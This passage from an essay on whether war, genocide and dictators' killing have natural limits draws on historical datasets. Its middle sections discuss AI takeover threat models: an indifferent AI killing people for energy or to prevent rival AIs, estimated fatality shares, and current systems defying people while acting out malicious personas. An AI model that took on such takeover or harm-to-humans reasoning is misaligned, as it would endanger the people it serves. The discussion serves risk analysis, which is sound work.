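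Stephen Clare, who has written on the risk of great-power war, used these numbers to estimate the risk from future wars. If wars keep breaking out about once every two years, the chance of one at least twice as bad as the Second World War by 2100 is roughly 18 percent, and the chance of one that kills 8 billion people is about 1.2 percent. His own forecast for an extinction-level war was slightly lower, at just under 1 percent, because he thought wars had probably become less frequent since 1945.

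For a war to cause 8 billion battle deaths, everyone on Earth, infants included, would have to die as a combatant. Clare and Martin partly answer this by pointing out that about one civilian has died for every soldier in past wars, so extinction would take fewer battle deaths. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had a better objection, which is that a war would probably not continue once 90 percent of people were dead. A power law does not account for this. It makes a war that has killed 4 billion people exactly as likely to reach 8 billion as a war that has killed 4 million is to reach 8 million, even though the larger war might leave no governments to give orders.

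The lack of a third world war since 1945 is weak evidence that a ceiling on war deaths has appeared since then. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, and 62 percent of them included a stretch at least as free of large wars as 1940 to 2003. The calm would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could confidently call it more than luck. Under the same model, the chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. The risk may have changed after 1945, but Clauset concludes that the change cannot have been dramatic.

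### Other curves fit as well

All of these forecasts assume that the power law continues far beyond the largest known war. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 datasets that people had described as power laws. They found that a power law was plausible for wars, but so were a log-normal curve and a stretched exponential. They also found that it is extremely difficult to tell a log-normal from a power law. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, used the same method on several sets of wars and found moderate support for the power law, but could not reject the log-normal.

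The choice between a power law and a log-normal matters a great deal for estimates of extinction risk. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor, while in the tail of a log-normal that factor keeps growing. A log-normal that matches the power law up to the Second World War can therefore give a far lower chance of a war a hundred times larger.

The economist Robin Hanson drew a more favourable conclusion about power laws from the same tests. In *Rah Power Laws*, he pointed out that no specific rival had clearly beaten the power law in the datasets where it did worst, and called this resounding support. This is a fair defence of power laws within the range of the data, but it helps little with a war hundreds of times larger than any in the dataset. At that size, a curve that fits the data no worse than its rivals can still be wrong by a factor of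 a million.

If statistics cannot show which curve is right, an explanation of why large wars stop growing might. In 2004 the political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky compared the 13 largest international wars with the whole dataset and argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law implies. One explanation they offered was that as a war draws in more of the population, more people press their government to end it. The other was that the world has a limited number of states, alliances and weapons, and leaders can manage only a limited number of fronts at once. Clare and Martin found neither explanation fully convincing, and 13 wars is a small sample. Public pressure also did little to end the Second World War in Germany, which fought on until its enemies had occupied most of the country. Both explanations are at least about real causes, though, and both concern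 human societies at war.

### How wars grow

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares battle deaths from one year to the next, rather than total deaths, in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Large wars became large by escalating. They were not unusually long, and most did not begin with intense fighting. Each additional year of war carried about a 10 percent risk that battle deaths would roughly double and a 1 percent risk that they would increase tenfold or more. Decreases of the same size were about equally likely.

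Year-by-year simulations without escalation failed to produce large enough wars between states. Simulations with escalation closely matched the sizes of real wars between states since 1823, provided that a war that was already huge remained as likely to grow as to shrink. Civil wars, however, had a slight tendency to become less deadly once they were killing more than about 500 people a year in battle, and this was enough to explain why very large civil wars are so rare.

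This is the closest anyone has come to finding a ceiling in the data. Clauset and colleagues suggest several possible causes, such as the limited population of a single country, rebels' difficulty finding recruits, exhaustion, and pressure from abroad. They have not yet tested any of these. They expect that rebels who come to act like a state, as in the Chinese and American civil wars, would be freer to escalate.

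The contrast between the two kinds of war is less certain than it sounds. The evidence on escalation between states comes from only 18 wars and 97 year-to-year changes. The data also cover only battle deaths. Three of the worst events in the table of death tolls, the Three Kingdoms wars, the An Lushan rebellion and the Taiping war, took place inside China. Most victims of the Taiping war did not die in battle, so whatever reduces the fighting in a civil war may not prevent deaths from starvation.

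### A risk of almost zero

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, thought Clare's estimate was far too high. In 2023 he took annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world population, and assumed that an equal number of civilians died. He then fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. The median of the 100 best fits gave an annual extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion, or once in 16 trillion years.

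The power law was among Grilo's curves, and it gave 0.012 percent a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. The disagreement therefore came from Grilo's decision to take the median of many curves and had little to do with the data. The mean of the same 100 fits was 0.13 percent a year, about ten times Clare's estimate and some twenty billion times the median.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for using something close to the mean of the curves' estimates here. The data don't show which curve is true, so the overall risk is the average across them, weighted by how likely each is to be true. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the true curve gives an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10,000 a year, however small the other curves' estimates are.

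Grilo accepted part of this in theory, but replied that a simple mean discards the information in the low estimates and depends too heavily on a few unreliable curves. He also noted that for the risk to be as high as Clare estimated, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would need about a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. Clare thought that was high, though perhaps not ludicrous, and conceded that his estimate had been too high, perhaps by a factor of ten. He still did not believe the risk was as low as one in 16 trillion while countries held such large nuclear arsenals.

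Greenblatt has the better argument. Grilo is right that the extreme curves deserve less weight, but his estimate is so low that even a very small weight on them would add far more risk than the estimate itself. We can't rule out the middling estimates from history either, because humanity would have had a better than even chance of surviving the last six centuries even at a risk of 0.1 percent a year.

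In 2024 Grilo repeated the exercise in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, with data that covered 1400 to 2000 and included civilians. Across the curves, the median extinction risk was zero and the mean was 0.59 percent a year, while the highest twentieth gave about 5 percent or more. Grilo rightly dismissed 5 percent, since humanity would almost certainly not have survived those six centuries at that risk. But the results for two of the most widely used curves had changed since 2023. The generalised Pareto rose from exactly zero to 0.035 percent, while the power law fell from 0.012 percent to effectively zero.

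Because the results varied so much, Grilo put more weight on another test, in which he fitted power laws to fewer and fewer of the worst years. When he used only the worst 32 years, his estimate of the annual extinction risk fell to about 9 in a trillion. He took this as evidence that the tail drops steeply once a year's deaths pass about 0.1 percent of the world population.

The Thirty Years' War may explain that drop. It is the main reason the worst years in his data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century. Those years rank worst only because he corrected for missing records, which multiplied deaths in the 1630s by about twelve. The correction relies on an estimate by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called the estimate little better than a "wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the worst years fall in the two world wars. The 32 points may therefore largely describe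 a single war, and thirty similar years followed by nothing worse would look like a steep drop.

Grilo counts deaths by year, while most researchers count them by war. Clare objected that the years of a war are not independent of each other. Grilo answered that a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without causing extinction, because people go on having children. The world population grew by nearly 5 percent during the Second World War. This is a good point about ordinary wars, but if the calculation treats each year as independent, it leaves out a slow extermination in which each year's killing makes the next year's easier.

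Clauset, who commented on Grilo's 2023 draft, wrote that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo says his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He offers them as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, but thinks only extraordinary evidence would justify a large change. He notes that the share of humanity that died in conflicts each year did not rise between 1400 and 2000, even though weapons improved enormously.

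### Which past events to count

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the reference class, the set of past events used to judge a future one. Greenblatt pointed out that Grilo's method, applied to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, would give practically no chance of an asteroid killing a billion people. We can correct that estimate only because other evidence shows how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Grilo replied that the war data come much closer to the event being predicted. By his 2023 figures, the worst year of war killed about 0.3 percent of humanity, so killing everyone would take a few hundred times as many deaths, while asteroid deaths have come nowhere near 0.3 percent.

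Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, got a different result by counting historical catastrophes in general rather than wars alone. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he found that above a loss of 1 percent of the population, a catastrophe ten times as large is roughly a tenth as likely. A loss of 1 percent occurs about twice a century and a loss of 10 percent about once in five centuries. If that pattern continued, a loss of 100 percent would occur about once in 5,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years, so either the likelihood falls faster before losses reach 100 percent or the rate for recent centuries does not apply to most of our past.

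Lists of past catastrophes also can't include any that would have left no one to record them. Grilo doubts that this distorts his results much, because near misses would still be on the list and there are none. This is a reasonable answer if extinction would be the worst case of a kind of event that usually does less damage, but it is weaker if that kind of event would produce no near misses.

Another critic asked Grilo whether the same reasoning would also rule out extinction from AI, since cars and factory machines have killed only a tiny share of humanity. Grilo agreed that it would be a mistake to conclude from those deaths that no machine will ever kill everyone. He suggested that a better comparison for advanced AI is the way species die out, often after the arrival of a new species that they have had no chance to adapt to and that does not depend on them. He still thinks past wars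 are good evidence that a war fought with AI would not cause extinction. But although his estimates for war are the lowest, he treats an AI that kills people for its own ends as a separate question, and agrees that an astronomically low estimate would make no sense there.

### When the killer is not human

Grilo compared extinction by war to a person growing tall enough to reach the Sun. He argued that the record of human heights is enough to dismiss that as absurd, without waiting for more data. A critic replied that we dismiss it because we know about bones, muscles, food and air. The record of heights alone can mislead. A bell curve fitted to ordinary men makes a height of 2.42 metres practically impossible, yet several people born since 1980 have grown taller than that. At least some of them had medical conditions that made their bodies keep growing, so a different process determined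 their height than that of the men used to fit the curve.

An AI adversary could be an exception of this kind. The fitted curves are based on wars between humans. If death tolls stayed down because the killers were mortal, had narrow aims and needed followers, an adversary without those limits would follow a different curve, which nobody has the data to draw. Even if those limits had no such effect, researchers have not found a ceiling on deaths in wars between states.

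The distribution of deaths from AI might also have a different shape. Under a power law, smaller events are more likely than huge ones by a fixed ratio. If the tail exponent is 0.63, someone who gives AI a 6 percent chance of killing everyone in the next ten years should also give it about a 26 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. Many people who worry about AI would reject the second number, because they expect a hostile system either to fail early, with few deaths, or to succeed completely. They may be wrong, since a long struggle between people and machines could escalate year by year as wars do, but a curve fitted to human wars is not evidence that they are.

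Such a curve is more relevant to an AI-armed ruler, who would still be human and would probably face other states. But the curve reflects wars in which armies mutinied, deserted or ran out of men, and a ruler with machine soldiers might have none of those problems.

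## What the killers wanted and how the killing ended

Death tolls may have stayed bounded because most mass killers wanted only some people dead, or because armies, distance and luck saved humanity from killers who would have carried on indefinitely. Records of mass killings since 1945 suggest that most killers stopped without being beaten, though often only after they had got what they wanted.

### How 43 mass atrocities ended

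Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, assembled all 43 mass atrocities since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians. Earlier research had mostly asked whether sanctions or peacekeepers reduced the violence, which leaves out endings that had nothing to do with outsiders. Conley and Hazlett sorted the endings into three types:

- Sixteen (37 percent) ended *as planned*. The perpetrators achieved their aims, often by eliminating a threat they believed the targeted group posed.
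- Sixteen (37 percent) ended in a *strategic shift*. The perpetrators stayed in power and kept their goals, but pursued them without mass killing.
- Eleven (26 percent) ended in *defeat*, when domestic or foreign forces drove the perpetrators from power.

Atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, and the others 7.3 years. According to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, fewer atrocities have ended as planned in recent decades and more have ended through strategic shifts, while the share ending in defeat has hardly changed. No neutral armed intervention from abroad ended any of the 43 atrocities. Conley and Hazlett credit foreign armies with the main role in only four endings, three of which involved regime change.

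The killing in Indonesia ended as planned. After a failed coup in October 1965, the army under General Suharto set out to destroy the country's Communist Party. Soldiers, and civilians the army had encouraged, killed perhaps half a million people within months. In March 1966 Suharto formally dissolved the party, and open party politics did not return for more than thirty years. Tufts University's *Indonesia* (2015) concludes that the violence ended because the military had achieved its goals. The party had claimed about three million members, so most survived. The army kept them out of government jobs, but it no longer needed to kill them.

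Sudan's campaign in the Nuba Mountains shows what a change of strategy can look like. In 1992 the government declared a jihad in the region, where southern rebels had support. Party extremists wanted to remake Nuba society completely, while army officers wanted only to contain the rebellion. *How Mass Atrocities End* (de Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, 2012) describes how the campaign wore out the army, northern Sudanese grew unhappy with its excesses, and the rebels held out against enormous odds. The officers won the argument, and the government went on fighting the rebels at a lower intensity. The civil war lasted until a mediated peace agreement in 2005, according to Tufts University.

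The Khmer Rouge stopped killing only when Vietnam overthrew them in January 1979, and there is little sign that they were about to stop on their own. They kept widening the list of people they considered unfit for the new society. Tufts University cites Ben Kiernan's judgment that the worst slaughter took place near the Vietnamese border in the regime's last six months.

So nobody defeated the killers in 32 of the 43 cases. But the researchers call the process of sorting the cases "inherently subjective" and give nine of them a second possible classification. They classify the killing in Darfur, in western Sudan, as having ended as planned, but according to the Tufts University case study, it might have been a strategic shift, since foreign attention may have influenced the government. Moving that one case would make strategic shifts the most common ending.

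In this dataset, an atrocity can also end while the killing continues. It begins in the first year with more than 5,000 civilian deaths and ends with the last such year before two years below that level, so a government could go on killing 4,000 civilians a year after its atrocity had ended. De Waal and colleagues call some endings mere respites because the regime could start again whenever it liked, and they give Stalin's Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as examples.

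The dataset can't show how many killings ended before reaching 50,000 deaths, and it starts too late to include the Holocaust. The shorter atrocities also don't prove that killers who achieve their aims kill fewer people. Those killers may have finished sooner because their victims were weaker. The killings that ended "as planned" also had very different aims, from breaking a political party to destroying nearly all of a people.

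### When killers have killed enough

De Waal and colleagues distinguish killing as a means to something else from killing for its own sake. Guatemala's army killed as a means. Between 1981 and 1983, during a war against guerrillas, it killed 100,000 to 150,000 Maya. In Rabinal, the community it hit hardest, 14.6 percent of the population died. The army then turned to controlling the survivors through amnesties and a heavy military presence because, in one military leader's words, it had "killed them enough". Nigeria's war against the breakaway region of Biafra ended similarly. Some federal generals had made openly genocidal threats, but the killing stopped once the army won.

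The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, which summarises a 2016 book of case studies, reports that perpetrators generally want to gain or secure power and do not need to physically eliminate the targeted group. Such killers have a reason to stop once the survivors are under control, because further killing takes effort and gains them little.

Nazi Germany and the Hutu Power regime in Rwanda had no such stopping point. Both treated extermination as at least as important as their own survival and diverted resources to it from wars they were losing. The killing ended only when they were overthrown. In Rwanda most of the massacres took place in the first three weeks, so the regime's defeat came too late for most of the victims.

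Mass killing can also end because the killers have carried out their plan. In 1904 German troops drove the Herero people of what is now Namibia into the desert to die. The Social Science Research Council's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* attributes the end of that campaign mainly to the generals' belief that they had completed their task, though there was also an outcry in Germany. By most estimates well over half of the Herero died in the war and in the camps that followed.

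The Nuba campaign complicates the distinction. In the Social Science Research Council's *Averting Genocide in the Nuba Mountains, Sudan*, de Waal argues that the government drove people from their homes partly as an end in itself, to create a new Islamist society, and that it later became "ideologically exhausted". Even killers who want destruction for its own sake can lose interest if they stay in power long enough and the effort is demanding enough.

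None of these aims came close to killing all of humanity. German planners in 1941 expected tens of millions of Soviet citizens to starve so that the army could live off their farmland, but they wanted that land for German settlers. No government has set out to kill everyone, since that would include its own people. The Aum Shinrikyo cult came closer to such an aim but had far less power than a state. Limited aims therefore explain why no genocide was heading for human extinction, but they explain less well why some targeted peoples survived regimes that wanted all of them dead.

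### Why some violence never becomes genocide

Conley and Hazlett studied killings that had already become enormous, while the political scientist Scott Straus studied why other violence did not grow that large. In *Retreating from the Brink* (Straus, 2012), he argues that theories of genocide neglect places where genocide seemed just as likely but did not happen. He calls the forces that keep violence from escalating to genocide *restraint*. Staniland, reviewing Straus's 2015 book *Making and Unmaking Nations*, agrees that existing explanations predict far more genocides than occur.

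Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal. His summary for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Killing Campaigns* gives three main findings. The more threatening a war seems, the more willing leaders are to use mass violence and the more willing the public is to accept it. Founding narratives, Straus's term for the stories people tell about whom their country belongs to, also influence leaders. When those stories include several peoples, it is harder to present one of them as an enemy of the nation. Finally, in some economies leaders have a reason to hold back, because mass violence would destroy the income they depend on.

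Côte d'Ivoire had a civil war from 2002 and politicians who stirred up hatred of northerners and immigrants. It also had a long official tradition of dialogue between ethnic groups, and a cocoa-based export economy that depended on migrant labour. Many people died, but the violence never became an attempt to destroy a whole group. Straus argues that genocide needs both an exclusive ideology, which makes it thinkable, and a threatening war, which gives leaders a motive to escalate, and that restraint can work against either. The theory fits his cases well, but five countries are too few to show how much each restraint contributed.

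Outside restraint may be weakening. The American Academy in Berlin (2026), announcing an April 2026 talk by Straus, cited the silence over atrocities in Sudan as a sign of "a profound collapse in global commitment" to preventing them.

Most of these restraints work because leaders have something to lose. They need revenue, their officers tire of war, and their public may turn against them. An AI adversary might face none of these pressures, and the death toll would then depend much more on what it wanted.

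### What an AI might want

An AI-armed ruler would probably want power, wealth, obedience and perhaps the removal of some hated group, as earlier rulers did. Those aims rarely require killing most people, and AI surveillance could make survivors easier to control, so the ruler might have reason to stop killing sooner than Guatemala's army did. But a ruler who shared the Nazis' aims would have no such reason to stop, and might no longer have officers who could argue for a change of course.

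An AI adversary's aims are harder to guess. It might want people dead as an end in itself, as the organisers of the Holocaust did. It might kill them to remove a threat, as in Indonesia, or as a side effect of using their land and energy, much as settlers destroyed peoples whose land they wanted. An AI that killed to remove a threat could stop once people were harmless, but one that killed as a side effect would have no reason to stop while its projects were still growing.

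Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that even an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. He recalls that burning the living things in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he cautions that he did the calculation years ago. An AI could harvest both life on Earth and the Sun, taking everything that held more energy than it took to collect. Enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would freeze the Earth, which would kill people even if the AI never touched them.

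Soares also thinks people would remain a threat. They might be helpless against the first superintelligence, but they could build a second one that might be a serious rival. He expects that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building it.

Soares disputes the argument that an AI might keep people alive as people keep cows and horses. He says that the number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and that many of those left are alive because some people like horses. An AI that liked people would spare them too, but he believes that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which means getting an AI to want what its makers intend.

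The energy argument is weaker than it sounds, because by Soares's own figure, burning the entire living world would give an AI only as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same ground. His argument about rivals has more historical support, since perpetrators often killed to remove a threat. But many stopped once the survivors were harmless, and one commenter replied that an AI civilisation could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every human.

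Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, made the most influential reply in the comments on the post. He objected that Soares had not said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone, and guessed that its resources would increase by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. If it gathered resources at a steady rate for ten billion years, a month's delay would reduce its total by about one part in 120 billion.

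On that scale, very weak preferences matter. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on protecting the environment or on creatures they hardly care about. Even a faint wish to keep people alive could outweigh everything an AI would gain by killing them, though a faint wish to see them dead could be just as decisive.

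Soares replied that he had written only about an AI with no concern for people at all. He thought it moderately likely that a real one would care slightly about something resembling people, but he expected it to act on that concern by building improved imitations instead of keeping existing people alive. So the two men disagree mostly about whether an AI's faint concern for people would still extend to actual people once it could make almost anything it liked. Nobody has built an AI with those powers, and we can't tell whether it would want to spare people just from the fact that doing so would take few of its resources.

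Christiano himself put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. His biggest worry was war among AIs. An AI with no competitors would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but one that moved a few days faster than its rivals might end up with most of the resources. A weaker AI might also kill on a huge scale to carry out a threat, or because it had no gentler way to win. Other AIs might have a particular use for the Earth, such as a giant data centre.

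His point about competing AIs fits one lesson from the atrocity research. In the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Atrocities Early Warning Q&A*, Bridget Conley observes that governments, even predatory ones, remain crucial to ending violence. A single AI in charge could decide to spare people and order a halt. Several rival AIs might all prefer to spare people and still destroy the human habitat, because none could risk slowing down alone.

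### Two estimates of the deaths

Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill are judgments, with no past takeovers to check them against, and people revise them easily. One commenter under Soares's post first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, lowered it to about a third after more thought, and later suggested 20 percent.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AIs took over, an average of about half the people then alive would die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

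Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial growth, which might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. Like Christiano, he thinks sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's eventual resources, well under a billionth. He gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people. They might have picked it up in training, or might expect a reward from someone else who cared, such as aliens they met later. He gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never got round to such a small priority. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that AIs would have the motive and that it would be enough.

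Humanity's odds of survival would improve further if the AI had a stronger motive to spare people or no interest in rapid growth. After allowing for both possibilities, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

He thinks it less likely that AIs would actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that the change amounted to killing them. He gives this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. The third cause is the takeover itself, including failed attempts. If industrial growth did not wipe everyone out, he expects the struggle to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

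Together the three causes give about a 23 percent chance of extinction, close to his rounded figure of 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. This adds roughly 25 percentage points, bringing the average share of people who die to about half.

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent estimate. One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that developers who managed to instil genuine concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. If the reader is right, Greenblatt's 70 percent chance that a slight motive saves people falls to around 10 percent, and nearly everyone would probably die. The objection applies well to concern that developers instil on purpose, but less well to a preference that an AI picks up by accident from human writing.

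John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, answered Greenblatt in 2026. He expects an AI conflict to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, for four reasons:

- People would fight back. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would resist desperately, so the AI would either lose or try to exterminate them. He sees few situations in which it kills billions and then leaves the rest in peace.
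- Defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.
- Killing about half of humanity would require an unlikely combination of powers and intentions. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.
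- AIs may not be rational. Today's systems often defy people while hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona, so a future one might kill everyone even at great cost to itself.

Levin gives a 29 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or that an AI keeps a tiny remnant of it in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent. From these he derives that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. That figure matches a calculation that counts the first two outcomes as takeovers, for a total probability of 37 percent. If about half of humanity dies in the second outcome, the two contribute 29 and 4 percentage points to expected deaths, and their sum, 33, divided by 37 is 89 percent.

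That calculation omits takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If an AI won control with as little killing as Germany needed to conquer the Netherlands in 1940, and then let people live, the outcome would belong in Levin's 63 percent. If 10 of those 63 points were takeovers of this kind, expected deaths given a takeover would fall from 89 percent to about 70 percent. His number therefore depends on how often an AI that could kill everyone would choose not to, which is also what Soares and Christiano disagree about.

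The history of genocide only partly supports Levin's all-or-nothing idea. Massacres often followed the defeat of an army, as he says, but killers who had a population at their mercy frequently left a large part of it alive. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodians, and the Guatemalan army killed about a seventh of the people of Rabinal. The Guatemalan army stopped because its officers had the control they wanted, and the Khmer Rouge stopped because a foreign army arrived. Neither reason to stop would apply to an AI that had already beaten every army and had no use for the survivors, so Levin's prediction is strongest for that kind of AI.

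## The deaths of rulers

In the best-known cases, the ruler's death did less than one might expect to stop killing that he would otherwise have continued. Genghis Khan, Stalin and Mao all died in power, but most of the killing under Stalin and Mao had ended years before they died, and the Mongols went on conquering for half a century after Genghis Khan's death.

### Stalin and the Gulag

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Three weeks later Lavrenty Beria, who ran the police and security services, proposed an amnesty for prisoners in the Gulag, the Soviet network of labour camps. According to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*, some 1.5 million people, about 60 percent of the prisoners, went free within three months. Beria had already dropped the "doctors' plot", a case against mostly Jewish doctors that many people feared was the start of a new purge.

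The plan for the amnesty predated Stalin's death. In 1951 a deputy minister named Mamulov proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners from the camps into exile in remote regions, where they would work for the ministry. The ministry rejected the proposal after the head of the Gulag objected that it would disrupt production. The people freed in the 1953 amnesty were divided among types of crime in almost the same proportions as those on Mamulov's list. For example, people convicted of stealing public property made up 35 percent of his list and 33 percent of those freed. Tikhonov concludes that the camps lost money, that officials had wanted to shrink them for years, and that Stalin's death merely gave them an excuse.

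That probably understates the effect of his death. While Stalin lived, the officials could not get even exile approved, but within a month of his death the new leaders had approved outright release. Still, large releases were possible under Stalin, and the historian Alexopoulos points out that his 1945 amnesty freed over half a million people.

The amnesty also saved fewer lives than its size suggests, because the camps had become much less deadly. Soviet records show roughly 350,000 deaths in camps and colonies in 1942 and roughly 20,000 in 1952. Political prisoners, most of whom remained in the camps, staged mass uprisings in 1953 and 1954. The uprisings helped persuade the government to shrink the camps further, according to *Death of Stalin* (Gulag: Many Days, Many Lives).

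The worst killing under Stalin had stopped long before he died. The great famine ended in 1933. The secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and stopped when Stalin told them to. If his death prevented any mass killing, that killing had not yet begun, and nobody can say how large it would have been.

### The Mongols leave Hungary

In 1241 a Mongol army destroyed Hungary's army and began to devastate the country. The Mongols left the following spring. Ögedei, Genghis Khan's son and successor, had died in December, and the traditional explanation is that the commanders went home to help choose the next great khan. But Batu, who led the invasion, settled near the Volga instead of returning to Mongolia, and the Mongols did not install a new great khan until 1246.

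Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016), in *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary*, attributed the withdrawal to the weather instead. They argued from tree rings that a cold, wet start to 1242 had turned the Hungarian plain into marsh, leaving less grass for the horses and making it harder for cavalry to move. Critics replied that the Mongols had arrived at the end of a severe drought, so the rain would have improved the pasture. They added that the Mongols later stationed their main forces around the Volga delta, which is also marshy.

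The critics seem right that weather can't explain most of the withdrawal, but this does not prove the traditional account. Even if Ögedei's death saved Hungary, it saved only one region for a time. The dynasty had plenty of heirs who wanted to continue the conquests. Büntgen and Di Cosmo note that after Genghis Khan died in 1227, the Mongols paused only briefly before Ögedei launched new campaigns and completed the conquest of northern China.

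### Mao and the famine

Mao died in September 1976, about fifteen years after the end of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Local officials had reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state calculated its share from those reports, so it took grain from villages that were starving. From late 1960 the leadership began to take less grain, buy more abroad, give peasants back their private plots, and send people from the cities back to the countryside, about 20 million in all, so that fewer depended on state supplies.

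Mao accepted these changes after delaying them. In 1959 he purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy, and the worst year of the famine followed. If Mao had died earlier, millions more people might have survived. His actual death played no part in ending the famine, and it came after most of the killing in the Cultural Revolution, which was largely over by 1971.

### Assassins who missed

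None of these cases can show what would have happened if the ruler had lived or died at another time. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) estimates this by comparing assassinations that succeeded with attempts that failed. Comparing countries whose leaders were murdered with all other countries would be misleading, because assassins tend to strike in troubled times. War, for example, more than doubles the chance of an attempt. Countries where attempts failed also had the kind of troubles that produce assassins, and whether a bullet hits is largely luck.

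In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin. A bomb exploded in the hall 13 minutes later. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed several bystanders.

Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives and found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used some other weapon, and 59 leaders died. To check whether luck decided which leaders died, they compared those who died with those who survived on eight characteristics from the year before each attack, including whether the country was at war and how long the leader had ruled. Only population size differed significantly, and one such difference among eight comparisons could easily happen by chance.

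When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than when the assassin failed. The difference was still there ten years later but had shrunk considerably after twenty. These transitions could save lives indirectly, since democracies seldom massacre their own citizens.

Killing the leader of a country already in a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths made the war about 25 percentage points less likely to be continuing a year later. The evidence for this is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time, and the effect was not statistically significant in wars after 1945. In smaller conflicts, killing the leader made escalation about 33 percentage points more likely. Whether an assassination attempt succeeded made no detectable difference to whether new wars began.

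The data on wars count battle deaths, so they largely leave out massacres of civilians. One of the 59 dead leaders was Juvénal Habyarimana, the president of Rwanda, whose plane was hit by missiles in April 1994. Jones and Olken mention that his murder may have set off the genocide, which began within hours.

### Regimes that outlive their rulers

Most rulers who die in office die of natural causes, and these deaths seem to change less than assassinations do. Jones and Olken found that natural and accidental deaths had a much smaller effect on institutions, and only in extreme autocracies. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and concluded that these deaths usually leave the system intact. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of their research, the regime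 survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when a dictator left in some other way.

Part of this gap probably exists because a regime that can keep one man in power until he dies is likely to be stable already. Dictators who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, the two researchers write in Good Authority, compared with seven for those who left by other means.

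A regime that survives its ruler may still kill less afterwards. The Soviet Union outlived Stalin by 38 years, but his successors never repeated his terror. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2004) found that economic growth tended to improve after autocrats died, which also suggests that policies can change when the system does not. A ruler's death seems to help most when subordinates already want a milder policy and only the ruler stands in the way.

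A ruler's death also rarely comes soon enough to cut a mass killing short. The 43 mass atrocities that Conley and Hazlett studied lasted about six years on average, and the Rwandan genocide took about a hundred days. A man of 60 in a rich country today has somewhat less than a one in ten chance of dying within six years. Assassination adds little, since Jones and Olken put the risk for a national leader at under 0.3 percent a year.

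### Why succession matters in the long run

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the deaths of rulers matter more over generations. In a draft posted on Econlib (2005), he writes that "succession is the key to longevity". In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, he asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was merely lucky. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened under less zealous successors.

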